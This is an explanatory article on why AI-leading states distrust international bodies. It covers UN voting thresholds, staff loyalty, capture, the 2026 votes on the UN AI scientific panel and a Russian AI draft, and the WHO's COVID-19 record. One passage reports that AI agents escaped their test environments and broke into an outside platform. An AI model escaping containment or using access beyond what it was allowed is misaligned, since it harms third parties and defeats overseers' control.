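# Distrust of international organizations' neutrality, staffing and voting rules in AI governance

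## How international bodies vote, hire and choose leaders

An international organization is a standing body that states create by treaty and run together. Its members fund it, vote on what it does and choose the head of its staff. The best known is the United Nations (UN), which has 193 members, and separate agencies deal with health, nuclear energy, telecommunications and other fields. Researchers and some governments have proposed that such a body oversee part of AI development, for instance by checking that nobody trains a model beyond an agreed limit. Most of its work would concern a few AI-leading states, the countries that are home to developers of the most capable AI models (above all the United States and China). Each of these states would have to subject its frontier labs, the companies that develop those models, to inspectors it did not pick and rules it might have voted against.

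States in that position raise three objections. The first is capture, in which a rival state or bloc could gain control of the organization's decisions and use them against its stated purpose. The second is that staff could serve their home governments while holding international posts. The third is that most of the world's states have no frontier lab and, if every state has a vote, could outvote the handful that do.

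These complaints are often made together, but they need different evidence. To show capture, a critic has to identify decisions and who controlled them. To show that staff are disloyal, a critic needs evidence about individuals, such as who recruited them, who pays them, and what they passed on and to whom. The complaint about majorities doesn't depend on misconduct, since honest votes, fairly counted, can produce the result critics object to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing agreed rules, gives an example of this last problem. States with a controlling share of the votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model on which one country mainly relies. They might do this over a political dispute or to force a leading developer state to share its technology.

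The remedies also differ, and they can conflict. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that none of them could easily use the rules for its own political ends. This would also protect the approving states from a hostile majority. It would not address disloyal inspectors, for whom the remedies involve hiring, pay and access to information. A state outside the approving group might see the arrangement itself as capture.

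### Which organs can bind a state

Most organizations have a similar structure. All members meet in an assembly, often once a year, to settle general policy and the budget. A smaller council or board of some members makes many of the decisions between assembly meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general or secretary-general. It drafts documents, gathers data and, in some agencies, carries out inspections. Some organizations also have an expert panel, whose members advise as individuals and do not vote on behalf of governments.

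Under *Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations. States therefore have no legal duty to follow its resolutions, including those on AI in 2025 and 2026. Only Security Council resolutions can legally bind states, according to the United Nations guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Council decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine of its fifteen members' votes, including those of all five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), according to the United Nations page *Voting System*. Any permanent member can therefore veto a decision that all the other members support.

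The UN General Assembly has little power over its members except on money. A majority of the Assembly cannot order a country to admit inspectors to its data centers, but it can approve the UN's budget and set the share each member must pay.

Secretariats and expert panels generally cannot bind a government, but they influence decisions by writing the findings on which the voting organs act. A new AI body could give its staff more power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes a technical body that would maintain and clarify limits on AI research, development and deployment. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee that body. The loyalty of technical staff matters much more when they decide what a limit means in practice than when they draft recommendations.

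### Counting the votes

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population, wealth or technology. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, meaning more votes in favour than against. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* require a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget.

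Both majorities are of members "present and voting", which means members who vote yes or no. A delegate who attends but abstains does not count as voting.

Suppose an organization has 100 members, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. If 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain, the proposal passes with 40 of 60 votes, even though well under half the members supported it. If one abstaining member had voted no, the yes side would have had 40 of 61 votes, or 65.6%, and the proposal would have failed. A state that abstains to avoid offending anyone can therefore still affect the result.

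In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions, as UN News reported in *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council* (2022). The yes votes were almost 80% of those counted, because abstentions are excluded, but they came from only 53% of the states that took part. If 23 of the abstaining states had voted no, the motion would have missed the two-thirds majority it needed. According to the United Nations list of that session's resolutions, a November 2025 resolution on the International Criminal Court passed by 94 to 10 with 34 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 193 member states voted for it.

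A two-thirds rule also protects minorities less than it may appear to. The Assembly can add new categories to the list of important questions by simple majority, so a minority cannot secure the extra protection on its own. A 1977 United Nations legal opinion pointed out that a proposal does not count as a "budgetary question" merely because it costs money. The same opinion held that the Assembly cannot change the majorities written into the Charter, either in its rules of procedure or for a single occasion. A state worried about being outvoted is therefore better protected by a safeguard in the founding treaty than by one in rules that the members can rewrite.

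International bodies often decide by consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote when no member formally objects. Consensus falls short of unanimity, since a government may dislike parts of a text, record its reservations and still let it through. A US government report on voting in 2024, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, found that the UN General Assembly adopted about 72% of its resolutions by consensus.

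Whether consensus protects a minority depends on what happens when members cannot agree. According to opinions from UN lawyers collected by UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, any member of a UN organ that follows the usual rules can insist on a vote, and the majority cannot refuse. The objector may well lose that vote. Each member has a veto only where consensus is the sole permitted method, which lets one participant "hold the others to ransom," in a phrase UNCITRAL quotes.

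The habit of consensus is also fragile. In December 2025, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, complained that members had called votes on almost all of the resolutions from the General Assembly's social and human rights committee that had previously passed by consensus. All 41 resolutions from the economic committee also went to a vote, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The Assembly still adopted the legal committee's texts without a vote.

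Some organizations use weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they contribute, as at the International Monetary Fund. Large states then care whether their share is big enough to block a decision alone. If a proposal needs 75 votes out of 100, a state needs at least 26 to block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is pessimistic about any AI voting scheme that leaves a major state without enough votes to do this, because the others could combine against it. It predicts that the major powers would bargain for an effective veto.

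### Staff and their leaders

Chapter XV of the UN Charter contains the rules on staff. Under Article 100, the secretary-general and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states also promise to respect the international character of this work and not to try to influence the people doing it. A government that pressures one of its nationals in the secretariat therefore breaches the article even if the official refuses to comply.

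Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, but also requires "due regard" for recruiting from as wide a geographical range as possible. How much geography should weigh is open to argument, and in AI that argument could be sharp. If the people best able to evaluate a frontier model mostly work in two countries, hiring on merit alone would fill the office with nationals of those countries, while hiring for geographical spread might leave it short of people who can do the job.

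These rules are harder to uphold under secondment, the loan of a national official to an international organization, often with the home government still paying. Secondment is useful to a new body that needs specialists quickly and cannot match what they earn elsewhere. But someone who expects to return to a ministry in two years has a reason to keep the ministry happy, even if no one there issues an instruction. Conduct rules published by the United Nations (2002) apply the Charter's standards to everyone the organization employs under its Charter authority, including staff of separately funded organs. An expert on loan who has no UN contract fits that description less clearly, so an AI body that borrowed its engineers would need to spell out what duties they owe and to whom.

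Expert panels can have a similar rule. Members of the commission that regulates conditions of service across the UN system may not take instructions from any government, secretariat or staff association, according to its statute, as quoted in a United Nations document. The wording closely matches Article 100. Only evidence about members' conduct can show whether they follow the rule.

The UN secretary-general has the most room to favour one side, because they appoint the rest of the staff. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation. In practice the Council does most of the choosing, since a candidate needs nine votes there and no veto from a permanent member. According to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, states nominate the candidates, who must disclose how they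 finance their campaigns.

The contest to succeed António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, shows how the veto works. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Eleven votes would be more than enough to win the Council's recommendation, but two of the four votes against came from permanent members. Any permanent member can block a candidate under this system, though none can install its own.

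By informal custom, the post also rotates among the world's regions, which this time favours Latin America and the Caribbean, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. A US envoy objected that the secretary-general should be chosen on merit, not rotation or gender, Massoud (2026) reported in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*. The Charter offers limited support to either side, because its merit clause covers the staff and Article 97 lists no qualifications for the secretary-general.

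Other agencies choose their heads differently, and the great powers usually have no veto. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 states appoints the director general and the full membership approves the choice. At the International Telecommunication Union, all the members elect the secretary-general by secret ballot, so a candidate can win despite objections from the United States or China by courting enough smaller states. Because the ballot is secret, a small state can vote against a powerful patron without being found out, but outsiders can rarely prove why states voted as they did.

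### What counts as capture

An organization is captured when one state or bloc controls its decisions and those decisions go against its purpose. Critics often use the word when only one of these is true, or neither.

Weak legal powers are the easiest problem to mistake for outside control of an international organization. An agency that stays silent about a violation may be controlled by someone else, or it may have had no right to enter the building, and the two cases look much the same from outside. They can be told apart by finding out whether the agency had a power it could have used and, if it did, who prevented its use. A veto is harder to classify because it lets one state block decisions but doesn't let that state make the organization act as it wishes.

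A country can lose a vote badly without a rival having engineered the result. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on climate, desertification and disaster risk by 181 votes to 1, with only the United States against. A majority of 181 out of 193 members has to include most of America's own allies, so the defeat can't usefully be described as a rival's work. On the same day, other states amended Russia's annual resolution against the glorification of Nazism to condemn Russia's use of the theme to justify the war in Ukraine, then passed it by 119 to 51. Repeated defeats by the same bloc are a reason to look for control, particularly if the bloc's members vote together on matters where their interests plainly differ, but they don't prove it.

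Dependence on a large donor is harder to separate from capture, because money does buy influence. A US statement of December 2025, which Human Rights Voices reposted as *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), called for a UN "accountable to the nations that fund it". The Charter gives a large contributor some room to press this demand by withholding money, since a member loses its Assembly vote only when its arrears reach the dues for the preceding two full years. An organization that responds by cutting travel and leaving posts empty is poorer, but that doesn't mean the donor has captured it. Capture occurs when the organization drops an inspection that its mandate requires because the donor wants it dropped, even if the donor pays most of the bills.

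## The UN's votes on AI in 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly has used these voting rules on AI, and the early agreement did not last. In 2024 it adopted two AI resolutions by consensus. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to the Associated Press report *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, published in Asharq Al-Awsat. China led the second, on wider access to the technology. By the end of 2026 the United States had voted against approving the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, and had joined most of its allies in opposing a Russian-drafted AI text that China supported.

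### How the Assembly created two AI bodies

In September 2024 UN members agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. Several months of negotiation over the details followed in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

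The American delegation could have asked for a vote on the AI text. At the same meeting it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus on AI. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Its delegate warned others not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the talks for a retreat from its main demands, which were help in building AI capacity and a real part in making the rules.

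The Panel has 40 members and publishes an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. El Salvador and Estonia chair the Dialogue, a forum where governments and others discuss policy.

Governments could nominate candidates for the Panel, as Russia did, and the field grew to more than 2,600. Three UN offices reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the Inquirer. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, so most of the selection happened inside secretariats. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, and governments could not vote separately on a candidate they disliked.

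The resolution gives the Panel some protection against national control. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest, and appointments must balance gender and geography, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The members elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) that two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese. Two seats are too few for either country to control the Panel's findings, but this also means that only a tenth of the members come from the two countries whose companies build the most capable models.

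Neither body can regulate anything. The Panel assesses existing research, so it has no inspectors and no right to demand a company's records. The Dialogue can discuss policy but cannot impose it. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a July draft from the negotiations, also limited both bodies to the non-military domain.

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one of the Panel's early publications described in September 2026 how AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disclosed the incident two months earlier. A paper like this can embarrass a frontier lab and the government that oversees it, but the Panel didn't need access to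 the lab to write it.

### The vote to appoint the Panel

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for the vote. It and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

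The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This objection concerns the UN's role, so it would apply even if every expert on the list were beyond reproach.

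She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had picked the members, the Inquirer reported. The vote is weak evidence of such influence, because America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list alongside Russia and China, according to a report carried by LexisNexis (2026). A list that all of them supported is hard to describe as the work of one bloc. The Assembly also did not give the Panel any authority over AI that governments would have had to cede.

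The complaint about selection has more merit. UN staff cut 2,600 candidates to 40 before any government voted, rejecting about 64 for every one they accepted. A state that distrusts those staff would want to know how they ranked candidates, whom they rejected and why. Mexico's representative, however, praised the diligence of the selection and the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions on the list.

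Replying for the G77, Uruguay's representative recalled the bloc's long-standing call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote on "such an important matter". The reply did not address the charge of authoritarian influence. G77 governments saw the Panel as a way into a discussion that a few rich countries and companies would otherwise hold without them. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's wanted it to hear developing countries.

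Britain voted for the list, and its representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures. If the Panel played down a risk that most of its members considered serious, outsiders could compare what it did with the procedures it had published. Without them, outsiders would have trouble telling political pressure from ordinary scientific disagreement.

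Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. This was the only objection at the meeting that rested on facts about a named person, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a charge that staff are disloyal. A job at a state bank gives someone a reason to please the government, but it doesn't show that he has taken instructions from it. The rules requiring members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest are meant for such cases, and one member out of 40 could at most influence the drafting.

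At the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits and investigates the UN system from outside. Nobody asked for a vote on the appointment. The United States was evidently willing to have its nationals take part in international oversight when the UN was the body being inspected.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

The next AI vote was far closer. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. All members sit on this committee, which discusses economic and development questions before texts go to the full Assembly. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), an article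 in the Russian parliament's newspaper.

The draft has 13 paragraphs and covers only non-military AI. Its stated purpose is to take stock of the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and to confirm governments' support for both. It also gives the UN a central coordinating role in global discussion of AI. Other provisions concern technology transfer, digital sovereignty, linguistic diversity and help for countries with little computing capacity, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). A human rights clause applies to the whole life cycle of AI systems. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text also stressed the need to keep a small group of companies and states from monopolising AI, according to Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи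 ООН* (2026).

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the opponents' reasons. The United States said the draft favoured some technologies over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no.

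Russia's account of the negotiations helps to explain these complaints. According to РАПСИ, other delegations had accused the drafters of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, and paying too much attention to open-source technology (software that anyone may use and modify). Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not intended to split the consensus on AI. He said the remaining opponents disliked the priority given to developing countries and the concern about concentrated technology.

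The accusation about selective quotation matters most for an international AI body. A co-chairs' summary records what speakers said, and no government has to agree to it. If a drafter copies selected lines into a resolution and the Assembly adopts it, those lines become a statement by the Assembly, which diplomats can cite in the next negotiation as something members have already accepted. A forum with no power to decide can therefore still supply material for the side that controls the drafting. Encouraging open source, even in a text on development, would also favour some companies over others, and several leading American labs keep their best models closed.

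Even so, Russia didn't control the committee. Russia said it had to cut its text to win support, and it still got only 79 votes. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. India and Brazil have their own reasons to want technology transfer, whoever proposes it. Chumakov described the supporters as states that wanted a digital future free of dictation by certain countries and corporations, and many of them probably voted for that reason.

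Accounts differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference doesn't affect the result. EconoTimes, which cites the UN's press release on the meeting, reports 47, while the Russian reports give 42. With 47 abstentions, 183 states would have taken part, the same number EconoTimes gives for a vote on sand and dust storms in the same set of decisions. But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution, so someone may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

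The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. If every other state voted as before, opponents would need to persuade 23 of the abstaining states, roughly half, to vote against the draft in order to outnumber the supporters. The full Assembly usually votes as the committee did, because the same governments are voting on the same text.

### How easily the AI-leading states can lose

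The United States and China together have two of the Assembly's 193 votes, or about 1%. A broader list of countries with significant AI developers might add Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, for a total of ten votes, or 5%. If every member votes yes or no, an ordinary resolution needs 97 votes to pass and one requiring two-thirds needs 129. The G77 has more than 130 members, so they could pass either kind on their own if they all voted together.

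Fewer yes votes are needed when states abstain or stay away. In February 2026, 119 states voted yes or no, so 60 yes votes would have appointed the Panel. In November, 136 states voted yes or no, so 69 yes votes would have approved the Russian draft. The 79 states that supported it make up 41% of the UN's membership.

On these numbers, the fear of being outvoted is well founded. But a government that counted every G77 member as a likely opponent in the November vote would have badly overestimated the opposition. Even if all 79 yes votes had come from the G77, more than 50 of its members would have voted no, abstained or stayed away. Paraguay and Zambia, both developing countries, did not support the draft.

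A two-thirds requirement would have changed the outcome in November but not in February. Under that rule, supporters must outnumber opponents by at least two to one. The Russian draft had 57 opponents, so it would have needed 114 votes, 35 more than it got. The Panel had only two opponents, so four votes in favor would have been enough. The higher threshold therefore does little to protect a state unless it has several dozen allies.

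The United States was outvoted both times, nearly alone in February and with dozens of others in November, but China was on the winning side in both votes, so the AI-leading states did not lose as a group. Votes on military AI have split governments differently. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that on 6 November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved two resolutions calling for closer international scrutiny of military AI, and that both the United States and Russia opposed them. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly later passed the text on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 to 9, with Russia and France among the nine. In that vote, a large majority without nuclear weapons told some of the states that have them how to handle AI in those systems. This is closer to the situation the third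 objection describes than anything in the votes on the Panel.

### What losing a vote cost

All of these texts, on both civilian and military AI, are only recommendations. The United States voted against the Panel in February and can still treat its reports as it likes. American labs did not have to change any training runs. The votes are therefore an incomplete test of what a majority would do with power over frontier labs, because governments vote more freely when a text is not binding. Some of the 79 might have hesitated in November if their vote had required companies to hand over technology or their own governments to pay.

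The votes show that many governments often want something other than inspection from AI governance. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned against slowing it in a way that shut others out. South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the technology's basic benefits. The Russian draft supported the Panel and technology transfer, and warned about monopoly.

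If an agency with binding powers had the Assembly's voting rule and membership, a majority could demand access to models or chips as a condition of approving new ones. Developing countries could fairly argue for this because they would share the risks of a technology whose profits go mostly elsewhere. The states with frontier labs would think, perhaps also correctly, that an agency they had joined to prevent accidents was being used to redistribute their technology.

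Some governments do want binding rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used the same debate to call for a UN convention on AI. Before the session, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported them, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). A convention would bind only the states that joined it. The Assembly's majority could write one over American objections, but it could not make the United States or China ratify it. Without them, the treaty would leave out most of the companies it was meant to govern.

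### American objections in September 2026

President Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The phrase does not make clear who would control an international body, since a "globalist" could be a UN official, a foreign government or an American who favours regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more specific, describing international governance efforts as increasingly subject to the influence of the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In the plan, the administration also objected to burdensome regulations and to cultural agendas at odds with American values, and neither objection depends on China.

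The day after Trump's speech, the Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", there or anywhere else. Because the United States has a veto in the Council, neither China nor a majority of small states could impose a binding AI rule on it there. If the administration worried only about losing votes, the Council would be the safest place in the UN to discuss such rules. Kratsios's objection included the Council, which suggests that better voting rules alone would not bring this administration into an international AI body.

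The United States has been more open to agreements with fewer parties. In the same week, it reached what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Neither government can be outvoted in a two-party agreement, and each can refuse further commitments.

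## The World Health Organization and Chinese influence

In January 2026 the United States declared that it had left the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates the response to epidemics. It had accused the WHO of bowing to political pressure, mainly from China, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The case is relevant to AI oversight because the WHO had to assess a dangerous event using data held by the government of the country where it began.

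President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In his executive order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the WHO for mishandling the pandemic and for its "inability to demonstrate independence from the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". He said that the pandemic began in China and that China paid the WHO too little.

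A year later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made the charge more specific, writing in a joint statement published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that "nations hostile to American interests" had driven the WHO's agenda. According to Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026), HHS also complained that WHO leaders had praised China despite evidence that it was under-reporting cases. Rubio and Kennedy were alleging capture, but HHS was complaining about deference, which a weak organization may show to any government whose help it needs. The WHO said the claim about its agenda was untrue and that it served all countries impartially, according to UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO 'risks global safety', agency says in detailed rebuttal* (2026).

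### A disputed exit

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The other members accepted these terms. The Trump administration gave the year's notice but did not pay the dues for 2024 or 2025.

Fletcher puts the debt at $260.6 million, while the Associated Press gives a WHO figure of just over $133 million. The WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, so the lower figure may cover only the dollar half. RNZ (2026) reported that the State Department denied the United States had to pay before leaving. Just Security's legal analysis *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* concludes that payment was a binding condition of withdrawal and that the United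 States is therefore still a member.

In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, agreed by consensus to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the United States still owed about $280 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The United States says it no longer has a vote in the WHO.

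Argentina, which announced its own departure in February 2025, had never reserved a right to leave. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* reported that the WHO's executive board adopted a draft by Argentina and Israel asking the Assembly to endorse the exit. The Assembly instead took note of Argentina's message and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. The WHO had been similarly ambiguous about seven Soviet-bloc states that walked out in 1949 and 1950, treating them as inactive members and later letting them return for a fraction of what they owed.

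The practical effects were clearer than the legal ones. Health Policy Watch reported that the WHO cut its planned base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

### December 2019 and January 2020

The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, when staff in its China office found a statement about viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. China had not sent the WHO a formal report. The WHO asked the Chinese government for details, and on 3 January officials reported 44 patients. The WHO alerted other countries over the next two days.

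By then, Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that the authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission. A team in Shanghai released a sequence anyway on 11 January, and the government shared its own the next day.

On 14 January the WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. That same day, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that such transmission was possible. The government did not publicly confirm it until 20 January. The WHO had itself gone beyond the Chinese findings on the 14th, when one of its scientists, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters that limited spread between people might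 be occurring.

The WHO's emergency committee, a group of outside experts, met on 22 and 23 January to advise on whether to declare an international emergency. Its members disagreed, and several thought it was too early. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency then. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January, then reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on 30 January. The WHO points out that fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China by then.

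HHS claims that late declarations wasted "critical weeks", but only eight days separate the committee's first meeting from the emergency declaration. Even so, Tedros could have declared the emergency earlier in January 2020, while the committee was split, because it only gives advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although its members had not agreed.

His public praise for China is harder to defend. On 30 January he said that China was setting a new standard for responding to outbreaks. Recordings of internal meetings, which the Associated Press also obtained, show that senior WHO officials had been complaining for weeks about how little China was telling them. They praised the government partly because they hoped it would then share more data. An organization under Chinese control would have had little reason to complain in private. But other governments heard only the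 praise, so they could not tell how incomplete the data were. This is hard to reconcile with the WHO's 2026 statement that it had shared everything it had "rapidly and transparently".

In May 2020 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that German intelligence believed Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to delay a global warning. The WHO said the two men had not spoken that day and had never spoken by phone. No one has published evidence that the call took place.

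### What the WHO had the power to do

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among WHO members, require a government to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but give the WHO no way to enforce this. *World Health Organization at a crossroads* (Leclerc, 2026) explains that the WHO cannot verify a government's data, inspect sites or punish a state that withholds information. If China refused to let a team into Wuhan or hand over patient records, the WHO could only ask again.

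The WHO had some powers that it barely used. Under the regulations, it may gather reports from unofficial sources and ask a government to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the information with other states when the danger justifies it. Tedros could also have told reporters that important data were missing. During the SARS epidemic in 2003, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised China for its lack of openness, even though the regulations then gave the WHO less authority.

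The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the World Health Assembly's request, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people. But it traced much of the delay to regulations that made the WHO slow and dependent on governments. It also found that after the emergency was declared, most countries waited through February before taking serious action.

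Critics have reason to ask how independent this panel was. Tedros had appointed its co-chairs, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, and one of its members was Zhong Nanshan, a prominent adviser to the Chinese government. But the panel made recommendations that any secretive government would dislike. It proposed that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators to sites at short notice. It also wanted directors-general to serve a single seven-year term, so that none would need governments' votes for re-election.

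The record of January 2020 suggests that the WHO was weak more than that China controlled it. China withheld information that the WHO had no way to obtain, and WHO leaders were more deferential than the rules required. They may have misjudged how to keep China talking, but there is no good evidence that China was making their decisions.

### The search for the virus's origins

China had more control over the investigation into the origin of COVID-19. In May 2020 the Assembly asked Tedros to help identify the virus's source. That July, the WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and that an international team would review and build on their work. China had a say in who joined the team, and the two sides would write the report together.

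The foreign experts spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, half of that time in quarantine. The joint report, published in March, rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the same day that the team had not examined this possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to get raw data. The United States and 13 other governments issued a statement of concern. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it.

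This is better evidence of control than anything from January 2020, because China influenced the wording of a finding published under the WHO's name. But China did not control what the WHO did next. In July 2021 Tedros proposed audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China refused. The WHO then set up a new advisory group on origins, SAGO, with 27 members from different countries.

SAGO reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had passed from animals to people. When the WHO published the report, it said SAGO could not settle the matter because China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at its laboratories. Tedros said a laboratory leak remained possible, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. He added that the WHO had also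 asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin, without success.

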